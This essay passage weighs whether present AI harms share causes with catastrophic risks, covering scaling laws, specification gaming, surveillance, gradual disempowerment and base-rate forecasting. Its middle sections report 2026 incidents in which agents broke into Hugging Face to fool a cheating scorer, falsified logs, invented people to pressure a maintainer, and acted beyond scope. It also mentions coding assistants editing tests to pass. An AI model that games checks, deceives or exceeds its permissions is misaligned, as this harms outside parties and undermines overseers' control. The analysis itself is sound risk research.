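A second complication is the *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or in a way that is hard to reverse. Allan and colleagues could not rule out a strong increase in Antarctic melting or the dieback of forests, and thought more warming made such outcomes more likely. They had medium confidence that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would not collapse before 2100. If it did collapse, the African and Asian monsoons would very likely weaken, so a fairly smooth rise in temperature could lead to a sudden food crisis.

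Warm-water coral reefs may already have reached their tipping point. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put it between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C, and put current warming at about 1.35°C. A reef's survival through the first degree would have been weak evidence of how it would cope with the next half degree.

Norman's phrase conflates continuity in the cause with continuity in the effects. Climate change has a continuous cause, but its damage can increase suddenly. The same distinction matters for AI. An Astral Codex Ten reader called Souf asked how current progress could produce something "completely novel", given that Alexander had called superintelligence a new class of actor. But climate change could also produce something completely novel to anyone alive, such as the collapse of an ocean current. To show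 that today's AI is irrelevant to superintelligence, a critic has to find a discontinuity in the cause.

### Why a pile of rocks never becomes a skyscraper

The best attempt to do this came from an Astral Codex Ten commenter, who suggested that Norman might mean there was no *known* path. The commenter imagined a Stone Age man who stacks some rocks into a little tower, then has a vision of the Burj Dubai, the skyscraper now called the Burj Khalifa. The man thinks he only needs a huge number of rocks, but no amount of rock would work, because it doesn't have the right properties for such a tall, slender building. People first have to invent metallurgy, high-strength steel, algebra and theories of mechanics. The chemistry of iron ore, which makes it all possible, doesn't look relevant to tall buildings.

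The commenter also argued that if the Stone Age man started to worry about "High Rise Building Risk", he might be right but couldn't do anything about it, and that AI researchers were in the same position.

One reader answered that AI risk has a known solution, not building AI, and that the difficulty is enforcing it. Someone else replied that this assumes current work leads to general AI, which is like assuming that stacking rocks leads to a skyscraper. Another reader asked the sceptics whether they meant that work on narrow AI was "exactly zero progress" toward general AI, or that nobody could ever scale up or refine current methods to get there. A person could easily believe the second and not the first, since even stacking rocks teaches something about gravity.

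The story shows that steady progress can lead to a dead end. It doesn't show that AI is heading for one, because the commenter chose a material already known to be unsuitable. A critic who wants to use the story against AI has to identify an equivalent of rock, some property of current methods that will stop them from improving.

It also matters whether people are working to create the larger danger. In a related argument on Astral Codex Ten, a sceptic said they would worry about fifty-foot dogs once someone had removed an ordinary dog's teeth from their backside. The reply was that there would be cause for concern if the finest minds of a generation were "engineering ever larger and toothier canine creatures". A company trying to build general AI can switch to new methods when the old ones stop working.

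### Alexander's reply about learning

Alexander thought people who saw no path were looking at the wrong thing. On Astral Codex Ten, he distinguished an algorithm that does a task from the algorithm that *learned* to do it. He made up a parole formula as an example of the first:

score = c² + 2a + 99999b

Here *c* is the seriousness of the crime from 1 to 10, *a* is the offender's age, and *b* is 1 if the offender is black and 0 otherwise. A 20-year-old whose crime rates a 5 scores 65 if he isn't black and 100,064 if he is. The formula is grossly unjust, and it will never do anything except produce a score.

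A learning algorithm starts without a strategy and finds one from practice or examples, so the same algorithm can learn more than one task. Alexander ranked algorithms by generality, starting with those that could learn only Go, then any board game, any video game, skills such as writing and art, whole careers, and finally the pursuit of longer-term goals in the world. He placed the AI of 2021 at writing and art. The month he wrote, DeepMind published work on an agent trained in a simulated 3D world. The agent could make a decent first attempt at hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag without having been taught either.

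Alexander argued for a fairly straight path by saying that human brains are much like rat brains, only bigger, and that AI systems likewise seemed to be "a blob of learning-ability" that engineers could point at different problems. An Astral Codex Ten commenter had objected to this kind of argument because mammals' brains, though similar overall, differ in structure and reach very different levels of thought, so more data or complexity might not be enough. The commenter was talking about self-awareness, which Alexander considered beside the point, but the objection also applies to ability.

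Alexander didn't claim that size would solve everything. He listed three advantages people still had over AI in 2021: bodies that gathered experience from the world, the ability to learn from far fewer examples, and a system of motivation and attention that nobody understood well. He thought the last was the most likely to need "real paradigm-shifting advances". If it did, future AI might not grow directly out of present systems.

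### What has happened since 2021

Events have mostly supported Alexander's account. In 2021, a company that wanted software to translate letters, sort complaints and answer customers would often have used a separate system for each. Now it can use one language model for all three, giving it written instructions instead of training it again for each job. Many risk scores and face recognition systems are still built for one purpose, but such systems are no longer typical of what the leading companies are trying to build.

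Competition mathematics shows the change from specialised to general systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, one of them built for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model reached the gold standard, solving five of the six problems directly from the ordinary text. DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematics, so general ability alone may not have been enough, but the general method had still overtaken the specialised one on a task that seemed made for specialists.

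In 2021, an Astral Codex Ten commenter predicted that a much larger model might learn to operate "a basic internet terminal or robot" in a human-like way, just from a massive amount of input. Companies now sell models that use a web browser, write and run programs, and keep working on a task through many steps. But these abilities didn't come from input alone, because developers also did a lot of trial-and-error training that rewarded the models for completing tasks. This has also reduced the gap that worried Alexander most. Whatever motivation is, a model can now pursue an assigned goal for long enough to cause trouble, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

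The same AI models now raise both short-term and long-term concerns. A chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer can also be the model that developers test for its ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. This overlap was hardly possible when the standard example of near-term harm was a formula used in parole decisions.

It's harder to say how far along the path AI has come, because nobody has an equivalent of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The nearest thing is a *scaling law*. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls predictably as developers use more computing power to train it. If the model's size and data grow in step, loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%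 (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89).

This relationship is impressively regular, but it predicts loss, which isn't itself the danger. No accepted formula converts an 11% reduction in loss into a higher chance that a model can plan a cyberattack. The law also covers only the first stage of training, and much of the recent improvement comes from later stages and from giving models more time to work on an answer.

Test scores are closer to what matters. Models have gone from poor to near-perfect on one test after another, which is evidence of rapid progress, but a test can't measure further progress once scores are near-perfect. Like the hurricane records, the scores also have more than one possible explanation. They might reflect a general ability that will keep growing, or skill at the kinds of tasks whose answers developers can easily check.

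### The case that sceptics can still make

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong thing to build on. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't acquire a good model of the physical world, so it can't properly plan by predicting the effects of its actions. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text, and that a child can learn to clear a dinner table without millions of attempts. Unlike the Burj Dubai story, his argument includes a specific property that is supposed to limit current methods. It is also close to Alexander's own list of what AI was missing in 2021.

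The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different complaint, that neural networks are good at cases that resemble their training data but unreliable outside them. He argues that this is why fluent models still make up facts and fail unexpectedly. He has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. When newer models do better by writing and running a program instead of guessing the answer, Marcus takes this as support for his view, since the program is a symbolic tool. On this view, the success of recent systems doesn't prove that making networks bigger was enough.

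Both arguments are reasonable, and success at mathematics and programming doesn't refute them. A computer can check many of the answers in those fields, so developers can run as much practice as they can pay for. Running a hospital or winning a war offers no such practice. Early sceptics did badly when they named particular things that AI would never do, but LeCun and Marcus could be wrong about some predictions of this kind and still be right that reliable general intelligence needs another major idea.

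But their arguments don't support Norman's "it won't". LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually and is working on a different design to get them there. Marcus also thinks general AI is possible. They disagree with Alexander about the approach, and a new approach may still build on the old one. An Astral Codex Ten commenter suggested in 2021 that competent narrow algorithms could be the "robot butlers" that make it easier for a general AI to gain power. Less dramatically, and unlike the Stone Age man's rocks, which never helped him with metallurgy, today's models already help researchers write code and run experiments, including those meant to find better designs.

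### How much of the continuity objection is left

Norman's objection is still correct for the parole formula and for any other system that does one fixed job. Nobody should expect the harm from such a system to grow into a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and a critic who cites it as evidence of that danger is mistaken. For general-purpose models, the claim that present AI has little to do with general AI was arguable in 2021 but is very hard to defend now. Defenders of Acemoglu's article couldn't use both this claim and the argument that the two risks share a cause, and they would do better to keep the argument about a shared cause.

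The climate comparison still overstates how much anyone knows about future AI danger. A climate scientist can calculate how much another 1,000 billion tonnes of emissions will raise the temperature, to within about 40%. An AI researcher can say that another tenfold increase in computing will probably produce a better model, but not whether that model could escape human control, or whether any amount of computing would produce one that could. Present systems are therefore a good reason to take the future danger seriously, even though they are a poor basis for calculating its size.

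The Burj Dubai argument about preparation also still has some merit. If LeCun is right that a new design is needed, methods for inspecting and controlling language models may work badly on whatever replaces them. But people who work on those methods now study models that are already in use, whereas the analogy describes preparing for a building seen only in a vision.

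## Check which present harms share a cause with which catastrophes

Present harms from AI don't necessarily lead to worse ones, even though general-purpose models may lead to more dangerous successors. A biased parole score has little in common with an agent that breaks into a company's servers. Catastrophes also differ in how they would come about, as a rogue superintelligence and a permanent dictatorship would. So it's better to compare one present harm with one catastrophe at a time, asking what causes the harm now, whether the same cause would help bring about the catastrophe, and what else would have to happen first.

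### Misused tools and a new kind of actor

Alexander put superintelligence in its own category because it would be a new kind of actor. On Astral Codex Ten, he added the printing press to his comparison with electricity. The press also distorted public debate and made governing harder, but he doubted that supervision by the 16th-century Catholic Church would have left the world better off. People use such technologies as tools, sometimes for bad ends, whereas a superintelligent AI would choose its own actions. He called "technology misusing itself" a novel problem.

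This affects how anyone could stop the harm. Arresting a burglar stops his break-ins because a crowbar does nothing without someone using it. An AI system pursuing a harmful aim might continue after an arrest, and there may be nobody to arrest in the first place.

But some harms don't fit on either side of Alexander's distinction. An employer who replaces forty clerks with software isn't misusing it, and the software does what the employer bought it for. A hospital can use a biased algorithm in good faith. These harms come from ordinary incentives or honest mistakes, so we can't use the distinction to judge whether they lead to anything worse.

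### Meeting the measured goal instead of the intended one

The closest link between a present harm and loss of control is *specification gaming*, in which an AI system satisfies the goal its developers measured without doing what they wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting that a program that earned more points would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

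Programming assistants do something similar when someone asks them to fix code that fails its tests and they change the tests instead. Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence" is largely this problem. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, and a more capable system can find more ways to get the reward without doing the job.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the usual argument for how a badly chosen goal could end in catastrophe. The argument relies on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a silly one. *Instrumental convergence* is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. In an example that goes back to the AI pioneer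 Marvin Minsky, an AI is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers, although nobody has misused it and it isn't hostile to people.

The boat program couldn't do this because it couldn't act outside its game, and nothing in it represented the possibility of being switched off. A system would need goals that extend beyond its assigned task and enough ability to achieve them when people resist. Instrumental convergence is also an argument about what would be useful to a very capable planner, and for years researchers had little real behaviour to test it against.

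### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, covers the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a code as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

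OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. By then they had a shortcut to the right codes, but they expected the automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

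"Expected" here means what the agents wrote in their reasoning logs. Agents also acknowledged in those logs that the attack was unethical and out of scope, but they joined in anyway. Some ruined their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, so they did more than chase a score, which is all the boat program did. However, the agents that volunteered often had little left to lose, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

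The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were also too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. About 7% of the records contained entries the agents had falsified. The investigators found only falsifications that were small experiments, but couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

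### The British test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a smaller incident of its own that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions came from a single episode, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

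In that episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure to what extent the agent mistook the real world for part of the exercise.

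Anthropic has reported similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one per 47,000 runs, compared with unauthorised action in one run out of twelve at AISI. But Anthropic had meant to seal its tests off from the internet, so most of those agents probably never had the opportunity to reach such systems.

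The three Anthropic models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest identified the targets as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also identified them as real, but then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. One incident per model is too little evidence to say that newer models behave better.

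### Whether the incidents blur Alexander's distinction

The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged their incidents to show off their models' power. That explanation fits the British case poorly, because AISI has no model to sell and was admitting to weak monitoring of its own tests.

If the accounts are accurate, the incidents are mostly examples of the new kind of actor. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But people had set the hacking tasks, reduced the safeguards and left some tasks impossible. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, a goal people had given them, and much of the activity stopped when their runs ended. They chose harmful means but, as far as anyone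 knows, had no lasting goals of their own.

In 2021, Alexander could treat misused tools as a present problem and a new kind of actor as a later one. The distinction still makes sense, but both now cause harm, sometimes in the same event. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to rob one company, and the agent decides to break into three others on the way. The criminal misused the agent, but arresting the criminal wouldn't explain why the agent went beyond its instructions.

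These agents were much closer to loss of control than the boat program. They planned around rules, and some tried to hide what they had done. But they were easy to stop. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. A system that people had lost control of would have to be able to prevent both.

### Surveillance and lasting authoritarian rule

Surveillance is a clear case of people misusing a tool. Alexander doubted that Acemoglu's remedy, oversight by society and government, would help the Uyghurs much, because their own government is watching them. The catastrophe people fear is that AI will make such a regime permanent.

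East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, for a population of 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading letters and keeping files. AI can now do a lot of this for the price of computing. Cheap surveillance would also help a regime find opponents before they organise. Kasirzadeh adds that people censor themselves when they merely suspect someone is watching. She also describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it.

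But cheap surveillance isn't enough to make a regime last forever. Rulers also need soldiers who will shoot and workers who will turn up. In Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back from firing on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. To escape this limit, a regime would need AI to replace the people who enforce its orders and run its economy, as well as those who carry out its surveillance. It would then have to outlast its foreign rivals, or at least control enough of the world that humanity as a whole couldn't recover.

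### Crime and mass-casualty attacks

Criminals use AI to write convincing scam messages, imitate voices and find weaknesses in software. The related catastrophe is an attack that kills enormous numbers of people, for example with an engineered disease. Both dangers arise because models give people skills they lack, without a reliable check on who those people are. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers at a drug-discovery company found that software for designing medicines could also design highly toxic compounds.

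To turn a proposed compound into a weapon, an attacker has to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and find a way to spread the result. Fraudsters want their victims' money rather than their deaths, so a steep rise in AI-assisted fraud would be little evidence of how many people want to kill at random. It might be some evidence of how well safeguards work, although developers can restrict help with dangerous biology more strictly than help with writing emails. Even a successful attack could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival.

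### Lost jobs and the gradual loss of influence

The catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear needs neither a criminal nor a rogue machine. They call it *gradual disempowerment*. In shortened form, the argument goes:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply will reduce this need.
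3. People will then have less influence over these systems, which may drift away from what people want.
4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to defend influence in the others.
5. If this continues, people could permanently lose control over their future, and perhaps the means to survive.

In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer also earns money by working. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, that money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to supply what ordinary people want. Similarly, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Political scientists have long made this argument about oil states, though Norway, which was a stable democracy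 before it found oil, has remained one.

The paper describes a milder outcome, *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the more extreme outcome, *absolute* disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't meet their basic needs. Much of its proposed remedy comes after deployment, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

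Present job losses, however large they turn out to be, partly share this cause, because employers have a reason to use whatever is cheaper. But disempowerment requires AI that is better than people at nearly everything, whereas Acemoglu's complaint in 2021 was about AI barely good enough to replace them. Governments would also have to fail to share out the gains, and political influence would have to fall along with wages. Influence doesn't always depend on wages, since pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but still have a great deal of influence over elections. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour.

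### Biased decisions

Biased decisions are the hardest present harm to link to a catastrophe. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%.

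The hospital algorithm's developers made the same kind of mistake as developers who reward points in a boat race: they measured something close to what they wanted. In that sense, bias and loss of control share a cause. But the hospital algorithm only produced a score and didn't look for ways to raise anyone's costs. A version that predicted costs perfectly would have been just as unfair and no closer to escaping human control.

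Bias might also contribute to a catastrophe by making people distrust institutions that they need in a crisis. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling in an imagined collapse, but the collapse would still happen without it, and she notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Bias is still just as serious for the patient who doesn't get care. Campaigners against bias weaken their case if they rely on a link to extinction, which they don't need.

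### Catastrophe by accumulation

More broadly, Kasirzadeh wants to challenge the habit of treating social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. She gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak about the danger of AI. In 2023 he said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious".

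Kasirzadeh argues that most writers on existential risk have imagined a *decisive catastrophe*, a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She proposes that there could also be an *accumulative catastrophe*, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story is powerful enough to end civilisation.

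This puts some present harms in the same class as an accumulative existential risk, and someone who works on surveillance or power grid security could reasonably claim to be reducing it. But it doesn't put them in the same class as the risk Hinton had in mind. Two risks can both end in catastrophe and still need different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for the decisive risk, and many separate monitors that share data for the accumulative one.

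There is probably a weaker connection between accumulated harm and a decisive catastrophe. A country with failing institutions would be worse at controlling a dangerous AI system, so accumulated harm could make a decisive catastrophe more likely, though nobody knows by how much. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to find a catastrophe from accumulated harm less plausible than a sudden takeover, but her story is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test the idea.

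### Whether people would correct the harms first

The comparison with greenhouse gases is weak in one respect, because societies can often repair social harms, while much of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air centuries from now whatever people decide later. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. After journalists and members of parliament exposed this, the government resigned in 2021 and the state began paying compensation. If people usually respond this way, harms may never build up to a collapse.

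In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because technological disruption has so often produced organised resistance.

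He is a little unfair to the people he criticizes. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes partial recoveries, and she claims only that society's ability to recover shrinks as the damage mounts. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so each attempt to resist would be harder than the last.

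Resistance also doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Parliament responded to the machine-breakers by making their crime punishable by death, and factory owners kept buying machines. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and he doesn't claim that resistance would keep us safe.

A related objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh responds by pointing to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. This is good evidence that shocks now spread globally, but the world had vaccines within a year and largely recovered, so the pandemic supports her critics about as much as it supports her.

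The agent incidents are a more recent test, and so far people have responded. AISI is tightening internet access and adding live monitoring to its tests. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. The U.S. Senate held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But people can correct only what they notice, and some agents were working on ways to falsify their records. AISI also admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

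The strength of the objection therefore depends on the harm. It is strongest for fraud, because the victims complain and banks lose money. It is fairly strong for bias, at least once someone has measured it. It is much weaker for surveillance, because the victims may be unable to complain. It is also much weaker for gradual disempowerment, because a growing economy could hide the loss of influence until people no longer had the power to reverse it. Nobody could correct a decisive catastrophe afterwards, so any correction would have to be made beforehand, in response to smaller incidents.

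### The links, harm by harm

The last column gives what would still have to happen before the cause of the present harm could produce the catastrophe.

| Present harm | Feared catastrophe | Shared cause | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that meet the measured goal instead of the intended one | People lose control of a superintelligent AI | Developers reward what they can measure, which isn't quite what they want | The system has goals that outlast its task and can defeat attempts to stop it |
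| Surveillance | Authoritarian rule that never ends | AI makes it cheap to watch everyone | AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers a regime needs, and no rival outlasts it |
| Fraud and hacking | An attack that kills enormous numbers of people | Models give people skills they lack | Someone wants mass death and has the materials and practical skill; extinction would take even more |
| Lost jobs | Gradual loss of human influence | Employers and governments gain by replacing people | AI does nearly all the work, governments don't share the gains, and political influence falls with wages |
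| Biased decisions | None in particular; at most, more distrust in an accumulative collapse | Developers use a poor measure of what they want | Unfair treatment of some groups leads to the collapse of a whole society, by a route nobody has convincingly described |

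## Compare the evidence and the choice of reference class

Researchers can often find and count the victims of present harms, but most of the missing steps between those harms and catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can count how often they do. This difference in evidence is probably the most common reason for ranking near-term harm above long-term risk, and it's a good reason where it holds. But people also forecast a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has never happened either, and some of the harm people attribute to AI today is surprisingly hard to detect.

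### One event, several base rates

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred within a reference class. Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of living to 80. She will get three different answers from the figures for 60-year-old women, for smokers and for marathon runners. If she narrows the class to people exactly like her, she is its only member, and it has no base rate for living to 80 because she hasn't reached that age yet.

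Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects everyone who uses probabilities. Even people who think a probability is a degree of belief, not a frequency, have to decide which facts about the woman to take into account. Hájek thought that probabilities were always relative to such a choice, so there may be no single correct figure for her chance of reaching 80, even though she has to decide how much to save.

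Political forecasters also have to choose a reference class. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could class an exit with failed negotiations, with states withdrawing from international agreements, or with forced changes of currency. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and argue that extinction by AI is far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind. People have tried to class it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

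The attempts also disagree with each other. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried various classes and ways of combining them. His starting probabilities for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He took this as a reason for concern that didn't depend on speculation, and thought worrying about AI was not a case of Pascal's mugging, the philosophers' name for demands like the space wizard's, where a huge threat makes up for a tiny probability. But most of his classes didn't support a probability of doom above one half. The highest figure is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, so someone who already has a view on AI can find a class to match it.

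### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a probability even when the event has no precedent. Assume that the event has the same chance of happening every year, that you don't know what this chance is, and that you began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *n* years have passed without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is:

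m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Zabell (1989) gives the underlying result in terms of balls drawn from an urn. Applied to years, the result is that if the first *n* years were uneventful, the chance that the next *m* will be too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula above.

Now take a catastrophe in which machines wipe out humanity, and ask about the next 25 years. The answer depends on when you start counting:

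| Start of the record | Years without the event (n) | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| The first electronic computers | 80 | 23.6% |
| The early steam engines | 300 | 7.7% |
| The beginnings of farming | 10,000 | 0.25% |

The first figure is almost 95 times the last, although the evidence about machines is the same in every row. The figures only show how much the result depends on the chosen period, and none of them is an estimate of the risk from AI.

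*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* discusses how to choose the year the record starts. In one of its examples, about the London skyscraper known as the Gherkin, years before 2003 don't count because the building didn't exist yet. By that standard, the record for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence hasn't begun, since no such system exists. With n = 0, the rule gives a 96% chance of a catastrophe in the first 25 years. It would not be sensible to act on that figure, because it comes entirely from the assumption that every possible yearly chance was equally likely.

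The unit of time can also affect the result. If something hasn't happened in one year, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that it happens in the next. Counting each year as 365 days raises that chance to about 1 in 2. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction for this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The correction makes little difference when the record is long (23.8% instead of 23.6% for the 80-year record), so it doesn't help with choosing when the record should start.

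Extinction adds a further complication, because however dangerous the past was, anyone who looks back on it will see that humanity survived. Several authors have argued that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring, much as interviews with old soldiers make war look safer than it was. Thomas (2024) argues against this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests why someone might agree with him. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. So survival can be evidence even if nobody could have observed the alternative.

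Whoever is right, though, the past provides little evidence about AI risk. Humanity's long survival shows that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but superintelligent machines did not exist during that time. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would be no better. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal thinks such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to current technology, not to the future systems people are worried about.

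### The case against AI risk probabilities

In their essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. One is to rely on past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they look at, but that is accurate enough to set a price. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable model, which is how we know that about one in 500 five-card poker hands is a flush. For large asteroids, scientists can combine the two. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any on record.

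Without past cases or a model, the forecaster has to rely on judgment. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. Among *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations for the forecasts and found the kind of speculation anybody might offer.

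Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the superforecasters' records show they can predict extinction by AI. A good record on elections doesn't show that someone can predict an alien landing, and they think extinction by AI is at least as far from ordinary forecasting. They also show that a forecaster could say 1% when the true probability is one in a million and still keep an almost perfect record. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

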